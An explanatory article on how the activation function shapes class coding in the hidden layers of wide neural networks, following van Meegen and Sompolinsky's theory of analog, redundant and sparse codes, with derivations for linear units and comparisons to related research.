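# How the activation function shapes class codes in hidden layers: analog, redundant and sparse coding

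## What a coding scheme is, and one task coded three ways

An artificial neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits into 0, 1 and 2, passes each input through one or more hidden layers, which lie between the input and the answer. These layers are made of simple computing elements called units, or artificial neurons. Training adjusts the connections until the answers are right, which requires the hidden units to respond differently to inputs of different classes. They can do this in many ways and still produce the same answers. One unit might respond to each class while the rest contribute nothing, half of the units might respond to one class and half to another, or every unit might respond to every class, more strongly to some than to others.

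The coding scheme a network ends up with depends surprisingly strongly on its activation function, the fixed rule that turns a unit's summed input into its output. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) derived this result for very wide networks and compared it with simulations in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*. The journal version, published in Nature Communications in 2025, keeps the result and describes coding schemes as learned features in which the class of an input dominates the units' responses to it.

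### The network and its activation function

The theory concerns feedforward networks, in which signals run from input to output without loops and every unit receives connections from the whole layer before it. The simplest case has one hidden layer of N units. An input x is a list of N₀ numbers. Unit i multiplies each number by a weight Wᵢⱼ and adds up the products, which gives its preactivation:

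zᵢ(x) = (1/√N₀) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The activation function φ turns the preactivation into the unit's activation, φ(zᵢ(x)). Each class r has one output, which adds up the activations of all the units after multiplying each by a readout weight aᵢᵣ:

fᵣ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢᵣ φ(zᵢ(x))

In deeper networks, each additional hidden layer takes the previous layer's activations as inputs, with a factor 1/√N in front of the sum, and only the last hidden layer feeds the outputs. The readout has a factor 1/N, which is smaller than the more usual 1/√N. This puts the network in the non-lazy regime, where training strongly reshapes the hidden features around the task instead of leaving them nearly random.

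Training compares the outputs with targets. With three classes there are three outputs, and the targets are one-hot, meaning that the output for the correct class should take a high value y₊ and the other two a low value y₋. The standard choice is y₊ = 1 and y₋ = 0, but van Meegen and Sompolinsky also use other values of y₋, including ½ and −½. A task with two classes needs only one output, with target +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

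They consider three activation functions:

- linear: φ(z) = z
- sigmoidal: φ(z) = ½[1 + erf(√π z/2)]
- ReLU (rectified linear unit): φ(z) = max(0, z)

A linear unit outputs its preactivation unchanged, so its output can be negative. Stacking linear layers does not expand what a network can compute, but linear networks are a useful baseline because their mathematics can be solved in full. The error function erf in the second formula is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so the sigmoidal activation rises from 0 to 1. It equals ½ at z = 0, about 0.9 at z = 1 and more than 0.99 at z = 2. A sigmoidal unit with no input is therefore half on, and only a clearly negative preactivation switches it off. ReLU leaves positive preactivations unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its output has a lower bound, like that of the sigmoidal function, but no upper bound.

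### Codes and coding schemes

A unit's code is the subset of classes that activate it, written as a row of ones and zeros. With three classes, a unit with code 1-1-0 is active for the first two and inactive for the third. Three classes allow eight codes, from 0-0-0 to 1-1-1, and each additional class doubles the number. The coding scheme is the collection of codes in a population of units.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky distinguish three types of coding scheme. In analog coding, which they find in linear networks, all units respond to all classes but with different strengths. Ones and zeros describe such a unit poorly, because a linear function has no threshold or plateau to separate "active" from "inactive". Sigmoidal networks develop redundant coding, in which a large group of units shares each code. ReLU networks develop sparse coding, in which only a few units carry class codes. The other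 ReLU units may still be active on many inputs, but their activity carries little information about the class.

The vocabulary overlaps with an older one in neuroscience, which causes confusion. Neuroscientists commonly order neural codes by the fraction of neurons that are strongly active at once. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) describes this scale. In a local code, each item has its own neuron or small set of neurons, which represents no other item. In a dense distributed code, the combined activity of all the neurons represents each item. Sparse codes lie between the two, with a different small subset of neurons for each item, and the subsets may overlap. The codes differ mainly in capacity and interference. A population of N on-or-off neurons can represent at most N items with a local code, while a dense code can use 2ᴺ patterns. But a dense code is hard to read out, and two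 items presented together are difficult to separate.

Analog coding is at the dense end of this scale. Sparse coding in a ReLU network fits the scale less clearly, because the older scale measures activity while the newer term refers to information about the class. A few units that each represent one class are closer to a local code than to what Foldiak and Endres call sparse, and the rest of the layer may be active at the same time. Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues (2019) similarly caution in *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* that a brain area with few active neurons does not necessarily use a sparse-coding scheme.

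A redundant code can be localist or distributed. *Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns* classifies a code by how many stimuli each neuron responds to, regardless of how many neurons respond to each stimulus. A localist network can therefore have many copies of each category neuron. By this criterion, a layer whose units all have code 1-0-0, 0-1-0 or 0-0-1 is localist, however large the three groups are. A layer with codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1 is distributed, because an active unit could indicate either of two classes.

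The locust olfactory system also represents the same stimuli in two codes, one after the other. About 800 broadly tuned projection neurons pass odour signals to some 50,000 Kenyon cells, and only a small, highly selective subset of the Kenyon cells responds to any given odour. Jortner (2013), in *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations*, modelled the step between them with random connections and a firing threshold. A Kenyon cell fires only if its summed input reaches the threshold, and the height of the threshold sets the sparseness of the code. The rule that turns summed input into output therefore affects the code here too, although Jortner's model does not learn to classify.

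### Two classes in three networks

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky compared three networks with different activation functions on the same binary classification task. The task has P = 500 inputs, each a list of N₀ = 510 numbers. The inputs are mutually orthogonal, meaning that for any two of them, the products of corresponding numbers add up to zero. Each input is equally likely to belong to either class, and the targets for the two classes are +1 and −1. Each network has one hidden layer of N = 500 units.

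The task deliberately uses orthogonal inputs, which do not resemble one another, and random labels, which follow no rule that a network could discover. If two inputs of the same class evoke similar activity in the hidden layer, the similarity must come from training. For the same reason, the task cannot measure how well any coding scheme generalizes to new inputs.

The researchers examined the trained hidden layers in two ways. The first was the kernel, which measures the overlap between the activations for two inputs, averaged over the units:

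K(x₁, x₂) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ(x₁)) φ(zᵢ(x₂))

For the 500 training inputs, this gives a 500 by 500 table of overlaps. The kernel is a standard tool for studying learned representations because it determines the statistics of the output function in wide networks. In this experiment, the kernel has a similar pattern for all three networks. When the inputs are sorted by class, the table divides into blocks, and two inputs of the same class overlap more than two inputs of different classes. The values can still differ between networks. Sigmoidal and ReLU activations are never negative, so their overlaps are never negative either, but the linear network gives the two classes activations of opposite sign, so the overlap between them is negative.

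The second way was to look at the activations unit by unit for one set of trained weights, and here the networks clearly differ. In the linear network, the units respond to both classes in a graded way, some strongly and some hardly at all. The sigmoidal network contains large groups of units with the same code. In the ReLU network, a few very active units encode the classes; the published plot shows only the 20 most active of the 500 units.

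This experiment isolates the activation function better than any other in the paper. The three networks have the same inputs, targets and width. In the theory for a single hidden layer, their readout weights also have the same Gaussian prior, which has variance 1/P and favours small weights. The paper's later three-class examples are less strictly comparable because y₋ is 0 for the linear network, ½ for the sigmoidal network and −½ for the ReLU network, and the value of y₋ itself affects which codes appear in a sigmoidal layer.

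### How different codes produce the same kernel

Two populations can have the same kernel even though their units code the classes differently. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky compare two extreme populations, one with a single active unit per class and one in which each class activates half of the units, and observe that their kernels are equal up to an overall factor. With a suitable choice of activities, the kernels are identical.

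Take N = 100 units and two classes, A and B. In the first population, one unit responds to A with activity √50 (about 7.07), another responds to B with the same activity, and the other 98 are silent. Only one unit is active for two inputs of class A, so their kernel value is (1/100) × √50 × √50 = 0.5. In the second population, 50 units respond to A with activity 1 and the other 50 respond to B with activity 1. The kernel value for two inputs of class A is again 0.5, from (1/100) × 50 × 1 × 1. For one input from each class, the value is zero in both populations because no unit responds to both classes. The two populations therefore have the same kernel. In general, k units per class at activity s give a within-class value of ks²/N, so two units per class at activity 5 would also give 0.5.

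Both populations can also produce the same outputs, +1 for A and −1 for B. The first needs readout weights of about 14.1 and −14.1 on its two active units, and the second needs weights of 2 and −2 on its two groups of 50. The sum of the squared readout weights is 400 in both cases, so penalizing that sum would not favor either population.

The general reason is geometric. The activations of the N units for one input are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space, and the kernel consists of inner products between such points. Rotating the space changes the coordinates but preserves the inner products. The coding scheme, however, depends on the coordinates. Shuffling the units preserves the scheme because it only changes which unit has which code, but a rotation generally mixes the units and, as van Meegen and Sompolinsky note, would hide the structure of a redundant or sparse scheme.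 For example, rotating the two active units of the first population by 45 degrees yields one unit that responds to A with 5 and to B with −5, and another that responds to both with 5. The overlaps are still 0.5 within a class and zero between classes, but each unit now responds to both classes.

A linear unit can produce the −5 in this example, but a sigmoidal or ReLU unit cannot, so the activation function limits which rotations are available. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives conditions under which nonnegative activity leaves only one optimal set of single-unit responses, apart from the order of the units. Nonnegativity alone is not enough, since the two populations of 100 units are both nonnegative and share a kernel.

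A sigmoidal unit's output never exceeds 1, so an overlap of 0.5 within a class requires at least 50 of the 100 units. This rules out the population with one unit per class at activity 7.07. The limit suggests why sigmoidal networks might need large groups, but it doesn't explain why the trained ReLU network concentrates the classes in a few units, since ReLU units could form either population with the same readout weight norm.

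The code also depends on factors other than the activation function. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) presents two ReLU networks that differ only in the relative scales of their weights. Both converge to the same prediction function, but in one the neurons share a learned feature, while in the other a single neuron acquires it. The editors' evaluation of *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* lists both the activation function and the initial connections among the details that shape units' selectivity in networks that learn two-way classifications.

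A comparison of activation functions can also depend on whether one counts the share or the number of specialised units. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a regression task with 25 clusters of inputs and looked for units whose weights align with a single cluster. These made up 16% of the active units with ReLU and 78% with GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. But the ReLU networks had more of them, roughly 610 against 335, because nearly 3,900 of their 4,096 units were active, compared with only about 430 in the GELU networks.

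The binary experiment of van Meegen and Sompolinsky keeps the task, width and prior the same, so the difference between the coding schemes must come from the activation function φ. This raises the question of which property of φ determines the scheme.

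## When hidden units learn classes: scaling, weight prior and noise

A network can classify its training set perfectly even if its hidden units don't encode the classes. We therefore need to know when hidden units learn the classes before asking which property of the activation function φ selects a coding scheme. This depends on the factor in front of the readout, how strongly training penalizes large readout weights, and the amount of noise during training. From these settings, Van Meegen and Sompolinsky derive the probability distribution of a single unit's readout weights and preactivations, in a formula where φ appears only once.

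### Dividing the readout by √N or by N

In a network with N = 10,000 hidden units, the output for a class is the sum of 10,000 products aᵢφ(zᵢ), one per unit, multiplied by a fixed factor. Before training, the readout weights aᵢ are random and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the products largely cancel. If each product has a size of about 1, the sum has a size of about √10,000 = 100. A factor of 1/√N then gives an output of about 1, which is already on the scale of the targets, while a factor of 1/N gives only about 0.01.

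Now suppose that training shifts every readout weight by 0.01 in the helpful direction. The sum changes by about 100. With the factor 1/√N, the output moves by 1, although no single weight has changed noticeably. In this lazy regime, the hidden features can stay random because 10,000 tiny readout adjustments add up to the needed change in output. According to *Beyond NNGP* (2026), feature learning disappears in the limit of infinite width, and inference reduces to regression with a predetermined kernel. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Lecture notes* that the representations in this limit do not depend on the training targets, here the class labels.

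With the factor 1/N, the same shift moves the output by only 0.01. An output of 1 now requires the products to sum to 10,000, so they can no longer cancel, and the average unit has to contribute 1. The readout weights for one class form a vector with N entries, and the activations for one input form another. Two random vectors of this size are almost perpendicular, with an inner product of order √N. The factor 1/N requires an inner product of order N, so the two vectors must be clearly aligned. Each class has only one readout vector, so the activations for all its inputs must align with that vector. Inputs of the same class therefore evoke similar activity in the toy task, even though the inputs are orthogonal and the labels random.

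*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) varies the scaling continuously. It divides the readout by γ₀N, where γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. The network stays non-lazy at any width if γ₀ is fixed, and becomes lazy as γ₀ approaches zero. Setting γ₀ = 1/√N recovers the factor 1/√N.

Other researchers distinguish the regimes by the initial weights. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2023), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, illustrate this with the exclusive-or problem, in which a network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with large initial weights learns quickly, mostly by changing the readout, and its input weights barely move. A network with small initial weights learns more slowly, and its input weights come to point towards the four possible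 input patterns. *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge* notes that "large" and "small" are relative to the size of the layer.

Defining the non-lazy regime by the scaling at the start of training can mislead, because the scaling may change during training. If the readout weights grow by a factor of √N, a readout with the factor 1/N behaves like one with 1/√N, which removes the pressure on the hidden layer. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky therefore require the readout to still have an effective factor of 1/N after training, so something has to keep the readout weights from growing.

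### The weight posterior in terms of training

The theory does not follow a particular training run. It assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, given the training data. With Θ standing for all the weights together, this weight posterior is

P(Θ) = (1/Z) exp[−ℒ(Θ)/T] P₀(Θ)

The loss ℒ(Θ) = ½ Σ [yμᵣ − fᵣ(xμ)]² sums the squared errors over all training inputs μ and classes r. Under the prior P₀, the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance σₐ² for readout weights and 1 for hidden weights. The temperature T controls how strongly errors reduce the probability of a set of weights, and the constant Z normalizes the distribution. As T approaches zero, only weights that fit the training data exactly keep any probability. These all have the same loss, so their relative probabilities depend only on the prior.

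The posterior corresponds closely to a familiar kind of training. Its logarithm, multiplied by −T, equals the following cost up to a constant:

ℒ(Θ) + (T/2σₐ²) Σ a² + (T/2) Σ W²

Gradient descent on this cost is training with weight decay, the standard penalty on squared weights. Adding random noise of the right strength to each step turns it into Langevin training. In the dynamics that Lauditi and colleagues write out, the weights eventually settle into a stationary distribution at a fixed temperature and finite width, and this distribution is the posterior. A long enough run therefore visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability.

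Practical training usually stops much earlier and adds no such noise. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), which studies the posterior of related networks, explicitly does not claim that arbitrary finite training algorithms find it. Helias and colleagues add that a theory of the end state of learning cannot answer some questions that depend on its course, such as the effect of a training curriculum. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky mostly bypassed training in their experiments by drawing weights from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. Noiseless gradient descent also produced class codes in their networks, though not always the same ones.

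### Why the temperature and the readout prior must shrink

The theory takes the width N, the number of training inputs P and the input dimension N₀ to infinity together, while the number of classes m and the number of hidden layers L stay fixed. In this limit, the temperature and the prior variance of the readout weights must both change with the size of the problem. Lauditi and colleagues instead take N to infinity with P fixed, so their networks have far more units than training examples.

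The temperature has to fall as the network gets wider. Fitting P inputs removes an error of order P from the loss, which raises the log probability by order P/T. But to fit them, each of the N units must align its preactivations with the classes on P inputs, which lowers the log probability under the prior by order P per unit, or NP in total. At a fixed temperature, this decrease would far exceed the increase for large N, and the most probable networks would fit the targets poorly. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky therefore replace T by T/N, which makes the two amounts comparable. During training, the factor 1/N in the readout makes the gradients small, so the noise must shrink with them.

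From here on, T means the rescaled temperature. Most of the sampling experiments use T = 10⁻⁴, which for 500 units corresponds to 2 × 10⁻⁷ in the original formula. Too much noise still destroys the codes. In a sigmoidal network with 500 units, no coding scheme appeared at T = 0.08, but one appeared in part of the layer at T = 0.07.

The prior variance of the readout weights, σₐ², has to fall as the data set grows. With linear or ReLU units, dividing the preactivations by a factor c and multiplying the readout weights by c leaves the outputs unchanged, but the prior penalizes large values of both. With one hidden layer, this rescaling reduces the penalty on the preactivations, which is a sum over P inputs, to about P/(2c²) and raises the penalty on the readout weights to about c²/(2σₐ²). The total is smallest when c⁴ = Pσₐ². If σₐ² stays fixed, the squared readout weights grow like √P, and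 the network can produce the same outputs with weaker and weaker hidden features. Setting σₐ² = 1/P keeps the best value at c = 1 for any amount of data.

The equations for linear networks show roughly how large this effect is. In the toy task with P = N = 500, one hidden layer and targets of 1 and 0, the readout weights for the largest class have a variance of about 16 after training if the prior variance is 1, and about 0.7 if it is 1/500. The second value is still about 350 times the prior variance, so fitting the targets makes the readout weights much larger than they would be under the prior alone.

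For a linear network with L hidden layers and a fixed prior, the readout variance grows like P^(1/(L+1)), and setting σₐ² = 1/P^(1/L) corrects this. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky use the same rule for ReLU, because scaling the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number scales its output by the same factor, as in a linear unit. For sigmoidal units they set σₐ² = 1/P at every depth. The two rules are the same for one hidden layer, but with two hidden layers and P = 10,000 training inputs, σₐ² would be 0.01 for linear and ReLU units and 0.0001 for sigmoidal units.

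A smaller prior variance means stronger weight decay. With σₐ² = 1/P, the penalty on a squared readout weight is P times the penalty on a squared hidden weight, so doubling the data set doubles this ratio. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky know of no common practice that scales weight decay this way, and suspect this is why earlier work had not observed the coding schemes.

### From the whole network to a single unit

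Even a small network with 500 hidden units, 520 input dimensions and three classes has a posterior over 260,000 hidden weights and 1,500 readout weights. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky reduce this posterior to a distribution for one unit at a time. The argument is easiest to follow for one hidden layer at zero temperature.

It begins by replacing weights with preactivations. The loss depends on a unit's input weights only through its preactivations on the P training inputs, which form a vector z. Each preactivation is a weighted sum of input numbers with Gaussian weights, so under the prior z is Gaussian as well, with mean zero. The covariance between the preactivations for two inputs is the overlap of the inputs:

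K(x₁, x₂) = (1/N₀) Σⱼ x₁ⱼ x₂ⱼ

A unit therefore tends to respond similarly to similar inputs even before it has learned anything. For the last layer of a deeper network, the kernel of the previous hidden layer replaces the input overlaps.

The targets then impose one equation for each training input μ and each class r:

(1/N) Σᵢ aᵢᵣ φ(zᵢμ) = yμᵣ

With three classes and 500 inputs, there are 1,500 such equations. Under the prior the units are independent of one another, so only these equations connect them. To separate the units again, the derivation introduces a number tμᵣ for each equation, much like a Lagrange multiplier in constrained optimization. A Fourier integral over all these numbers can stand in for the equations. With A and Z denoting the readout weights and preactivations of all the units, the posterior becomes

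P(A, Z) ∝ ∫ dt exp[−N Σ tμᵣ yμᵣ] × Πᵢ { P₀(aᵢ) 𝒩(zᵢ | 0, K) exp[Σ aᵢᵣ tμᵣ φ(zᵢμ)] }

where the sums in the exponents run over all μ and r. The sum over units in the original equations has become a product with one factor per unit. For a given t, no factor contains the weights or preactivations of any other unit.

What remains is the integral over t. Once each factor is normalized to be a proper probability distribution, the rest of the integrand has the form exp[−N E(t)] for some function E. When N is large, even a small change in E changes this exponential enormously, so a single value of t dominates the integral. Keeping only that value is a saddle-point approximation. The dominant t satisfies

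⟨aᵣ φ(zμ)⟩ = yμᵣ

where the angle brackets denote an average over the distribution of one unit. The network's output is itself an average over units, so this condition simply requires the network to fit its targets.

With t fixed in this way, the posterior is a product over units, and each last-layer unit has the distribution

P(a, z) ∝ P₀(a) 𝒩(z | 0, K) exp(aᵀtᵀφ(z))

The symbols have the following meanings:

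- a is the vector of the unit's m readout weights, one per class, and P₀(a) is their Gaussian prior with variance σₐ².
- z is the vector of the unit's P preactivations, one per training input, and φ(z) is the vector of the corresponding activations.
- 𝒩(z | 0, K) is a Gaussian density with mean zero and covariance K, the kernel of the previous layer.
- t is a table of P × m numbers that all the units share.
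- aᵀtᵀφ(z) is the sum of aᵣ tμᵣ φ(zμ) over all training inputs and classes.

Without the exponential, a and z would be independent, and the unit would carry no information about the classes. The exponential favors combinations of readout weights and activations that help produce the targets. The resulting distribution is the closest to the prior, in relative entropy, of all distributions that meet the targets on average.

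A case with a single input can be solved by hand. Let the target be 1, the units linear and both prior variances 1, so that P(a, z) ∝ exp(−a²/2 − z²/2 + taz). The output is the average of az, which equals t/(1 − t²). It is zero at t = 0 and reaches the target at t ≈ 0.62. The correlation between a and z is then also 0.62, so units with positive readout weights tend to have positive preactivations, and units with negative readout weights tend to have negative ones. Both kinds push the output up. Given the shared number t, each unit can be drawn independently of the others and the average still matches the target.

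Units in earlier hidden layers have no readout weights. Their distribution is also a Gaussian multiplied by an exponential, but the exponent is ½φ(z)ᵀK̃φ(z), where the matrix K̃ represents the next layer's influence.

### Where the activation function enters

In the formula for a last-layer unit, φ appears directly only in the exponent aᵀtᵀφ(z). It also acts indirectly through t, which must take values that make the network fit its targets, and, in deeper networks, through K, which depends on the previous layer's activations. With one hidden layer, K depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every activation function.

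For linear units, the exponent aᵀtᵀz is quadratic because it sums products of readout weights and preactivations. The logarithms of both priors are also quadratic, so the whole distribution is Gaussian, with a single peak. Units therefore differ only in how strongly they respond to each class, which gives an analog code.

With sigmoidal units the distribution is no longer Gaussian. Averaging over the preactivations leaves a distribution of the readout weights alone, P(a) ∝ exp[−P E(a)], with

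E(a) = ½ Σᵣ aᵣ² − (1/P) log ⟨exp(aᵀtᵀφ(z))⟩₀

The subscript 0 denotes an average over the Gaussian 𝒩(z | 0, K). Here E is a function of one unit's readout weights, unlike E(t) in the previous derivation. Since σₐ² = 1/P, both terms stay of order 1 as the data set grows, and at large P nearly all units have readout weights at the lowest points of E. A sigmoidal φ can produce several equally low points, and the units at each point form a group with a shared code.

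ReLU layers also allow solutions in which a few units encode the classes, because a ReLU unit's output has no upper limit. If a unit's readout weights and positive preactivations all grow by a factor of √N, its contribution to the outputs grows by a factor of N and can match that of the rest of the layer combined. These few units follow a different distribution from the others, so van Meegen and Sompolinsky separate them from the product before taking the limit of large N.

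### What the derivation leaves open

The theory covers fully connected networks with a squared loss, a small number of classes and almost no training error. It does not cover convolutional networks, in which many units share the same weights, or the cross-entropy loss that classifiers commonly use. For ReLU, it covers only networks with one hidden layer.

The saddle-point approximation is the weakest step mathematically. It is justified when the number of integration variables stays fixed as N grows, because fluctuations around the dominant value then become negligible. But t contains mP numbers, and P grows with N, so many small fluctuations could add up. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the approximation ad hoc. Lauditi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by keeping P fixed, and also obtain a Gaussian multiplied by an exponential that contains φ. This agreement supports the form of the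 result but does not justify using it when P is as large as N.

For linear networks, van Meegen and Sompolinsky checked the result with a different method that integrates out the weights layer by layer and leaves only small m × m matrices to approximate. The resulting equation for the variance of the readout weights contains an additional term, −(P/N)σₐ², so the original approximation is not valid in general. The error is negligible here because σₐ² shrinks as the data set grows, the same scaling that keeps the network out of the lazy regime. In the earlier example with P = N = 500, the missing term is 0.002, compared with a variance of about 0.7.

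They offer no such independent derivation for sigmoidal or ReLU networks. The evidence for these is that the readout weights of networks sampled from the posterior closely match the predictions on the toy task with P = N = 500. This is a meaningful test because the approximation is most open to doubt when P is as large as N.

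## Linear units: every unit responds to every class in a graded way

For linear units the single-unit posterior is Gaussian, so one can solve it by hand.

### Solving the distribution of one unit

Start with one hidden layer. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the single-unit posterior is

−aᵀa/(2σₐ²) − ½ zᵀK₀⁻¹z + aᵀtᵀz

where K₀ is the matrix of overlaps between the training inputs. For fixed readout weights a, this expression peaks at z = K₀ta. The preactivations are then Gaussian with mean K₀ta and covariance K₀. Under the prior they have the same covariance and a mean of zero, so for given readout weights learning shifts a unit's responses but leaves the scatter around them unchanged.

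Averaging over z leaves a Gaussian distribution of the readout weights, with mean zero and a covariance matrix U that satisfies U⁻¹ = I/σₐ² − tᵀK₀t. The numbers t follow from the requirement that the network fit its targets. Let Y be the table of targets, with one row per training input and one column per class. The average of zaᵀ is K₀tU, and it has to equal Y, which gives t = K₀⁻¹YU⁻¹. Inserting this into the two previous results yields

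mean response to the training inputs = YU⁻¹a

U² = σₐ² YᵀK₀⁻¹Y + σₐ² U

The last term is negligible for large data sets because σₐ² = 1/P. For L hidden layers, van Meegen and Sompolinsky obtain U^(L+1) = σₐ^(2L) YᵀK₀⁻¹Y, and the mean response in the last hidden layer is still YU⁻¹a.

This mean response is a weighted mixture of the columns of Y, each of which marks the inputs of one class. The unit's readout weights determine the mixture. These weights come from a single bell-shaped distribution centered on zero, so the code is analog, meaning that a unit's response to a class can take any value, positive or negative.

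### The toy task worked out

In the toy task the inputs are orthogonal, so K₀ is the identity matrix I. With targets of 1 and 0, YᵀY simply counts the inputs in each class. One hidden layer and σₐ² = 1/P then give

U² = YᵀY/P = diag(½, ¼, ¼), so U = diag(0.71, 0.50, 0.50)

A linear unit's mean response to an input of class r is its readout weight aᵣ divided by the r-th diagonal entry of U. For example, suppose a unit has readout weights 1.0, −0.5 and 0.1, and the diagonal entries of U are 0.71, 0.50 and 0.50. Its mean response is 1.0/0.71 = 1.41 to the first class, −0.5/0.50 = −1.0 to the second and 0.1/0.50 = 0.2 to the third.

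On its own, this unit would be a poor classifier. For an input of the first class, it contributes 1.41 × 1.0 = 1.41 to the first output, −0.71 to the second and 0.14 to the third, while the targets are 1, 0 and 0. Averaging over units removes these errors. The first output is the average of a₁ × a₁/0.71, which is exactly 1 because a₁ has variance 0.71. The second output is the average of a₂ × a₁/0.71, which is zero because the readout weights for different classes are uncorrelated. The same holds for an input of the second class, where the correct output is 0.50/0.50 = 1.

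The average over 500 independently drawn units would still differ from the target of 1 by about 0.07. In a network that fits its training data exactly, weak dependencies between the units remove this error. The single-unit formula omits these dependencies because they become negligible in wide networks.

Across units, the mean response has a variance of 1.41 for the largest class and 2 for each smaller class. The smaller classes evoke stronger responses because their readout weights are smaller but their outputs must still reach 1. A unit's responses to individual inputs also vary around its mean for the class, with a variance of 1, so the code is visible but noisy.

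About a third of the units have a mean response between −0.5 and 0.5 to the largest class, and about 9% have one above 2 or below −2, with no gap in the distribution. Choosing y₋ = ½ instead of 0 would make U non-diagonal, which would correlate a unit's readout weights for different classes, but the weights would still follow a single Gaussian, so no gap would appear.

### Rotating the hidden layer

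The Gaussian result reflects a symmetry of linear networks. If the matrix A contains the readout weights of all N units and Z contains their preactivations, with one row per unit, the outputs are AᵀZ/N. Applying the same rotation O to both matrices leaves the outputs unchanged, since (OA)ᵀ(OZ)/N = AᵀOᵀOZ/N = AᵀZ/N, where the last step uses OᵀO = I.

This rotation applies to both the weights into the hidden layer and the readout weights. Rotations preserve sums of squares, so the Gaussian prior assigns the rotated network the same probability as the original. In a deeper network, the weights between hidden layers can be rotated in the same way. Every rotated version of a trained linear network is therefore an equally probable solution, and no individual unit is special. The argument fails for a nonlinear φ, because applying φ to a mixture of preactivations generally gives a different result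 from mixing the activations.

Rotations also explain why units do not keep their codes. Rotating two units by 90 degrees swaps their codes, apart from one change of sign. A rotation can proceed in arbitrarily small steps, and every intermediate network is equally probable, so no barrier separates the two arrangements and a sampler moving through weight space will drift from one to the other. This drift changes the individual units' readout weights but not the kernel or the outputs.

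Without a penalty on the weights, linear networks have even more freedom. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyzed all the weight settings that let a linear network with one hidden layer fit a given data set. Multiplying the input weights by any invertible matrix Q and the readout by Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, even if Q stretches some directions of the hidden space and shrinks others. They used this freedom to find a solution to a classification-like task in which the hidden representations of the items trace the outline of an elephant, so the overlaps between them have nothing to do with the task.

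When Braun and colleagues minimized the sum of squared weights, the remaining solutions differed only by rotations and reflections of the hidden layer, so the matrix of overlaps was unique. For orthogonal inputs, such as those in the toy task, this matrix is proportional to YU⁻¹Yᵀ, the part of the kernel that van Meegen and Sompolinsky attribute to learning. The Gaussian prior therefore determines how similarly the hidden layer represents two inputs, but not how any single unit responds.

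Trained nonlinear networks seem to be different. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) presents evidence that convolutional networks trained on image classification from different random starting points develop individual units with similar tuning. Arbitrary rotations would prevent this.

### How the code grows across layers

In a network with several hidden layers, the average kernel of layer ℓ is

K_ℓ = K₀ + σₐ^(2(L−ℓ)) Y U^(−(L−ℓ+1)) Yᵀ

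The first term comes from the prior and is the overlap of the inputs. The second is learned and depends on the targets. Since σₐ² = 1/P^(1/L), its strength is of order 1/P^(1−ℓ/L). With three hidden layers and 1,000 training inputs, that is 0.01 in the first layer, 0.1 in the second and 1 in the third. Each layer amplifies the class structure by the same factor, P^(1/L).

In lazy networks, the learned part is smaller by a factor of order N in every layer, including the last. Li and Sompolinsky derived this result in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2020) by integrating layer by layer, a method that van Meegen and Sompolinsky later adapted to the non-lazy case.

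The growth across layers was clear when van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled networks with two hidden layers on the toy task, with N = P = 200 and 220 input dimensions. The classes were barely visible in the first layer's activations but appeared in a graded pattern across the units of the second layer. Likewise, the kernels had weak blocks in the first layer and strong ones in the second. The sampled readout weights followed the predicted Gaussian, and those of two arbitrarily chosen units moved across the whole distribution during sampling, as the rotation symmetry requires.

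For this network, U = diag(0.79, 0.63, 0.63). By the formula, the learned overlap between two inputs of the largest class is 0.11 in the first layer and 1.26 in the second. The prior contributes 1 to the overlap of an input with itself, so in the first layer the class accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the units' responses to an input of this class.

This weak structure still matters because many inputs share it. If we sum each unit's responses to all 100 inputs of the largest class and divide by √100, random weights would give a variance of 1 across units. In the trained network, the variance is about 12 in the first layer and about 130 in the second. The first layer therefore contains a strong collective signal about the class, although it is barely visible in a plot of the activations.

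A similar increase across layers appears at the start of ordinary training. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated the effect of a single gradient descent step on infinitely wide linear networks with the same 1/N readout and one output. The step adds a target-dependent term to every layer's kernel. The term's strength in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, which equals 1, 5 and 14 for the first three layers. This strength grows polynomially with the layer number, whereas in the posterior it grows by a constant factor per layer that depends on the size of the data set. The first step therefore gives the right ordering of the layers but not their final strengths.

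### What the learned features gain on new inputs

One might expect a network with strong class features to make better predictions than a network whose hidden features are random. For linear networks, the average prediction is exactly the same. Averaged over the posterior, the output for a new input x is

f(x) = YᵀK₀⁻¹k₀(x)

where k₀(x) lists the overlaps between x and the training inputs. This is also the mean prediction of an infinitely wide lazy network, which is a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs for any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

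A linear unit has to respond to a new input x much as it responds to similar training inputs. Given its preactivations z on the training data, its mean preactivation on x is k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹z. The coefficients K₀⁻¹k₀(x) depend only on the inputs, so learning can change z but can't change them. They are also the same in every layer, so they combine the training targets into the prediction too.

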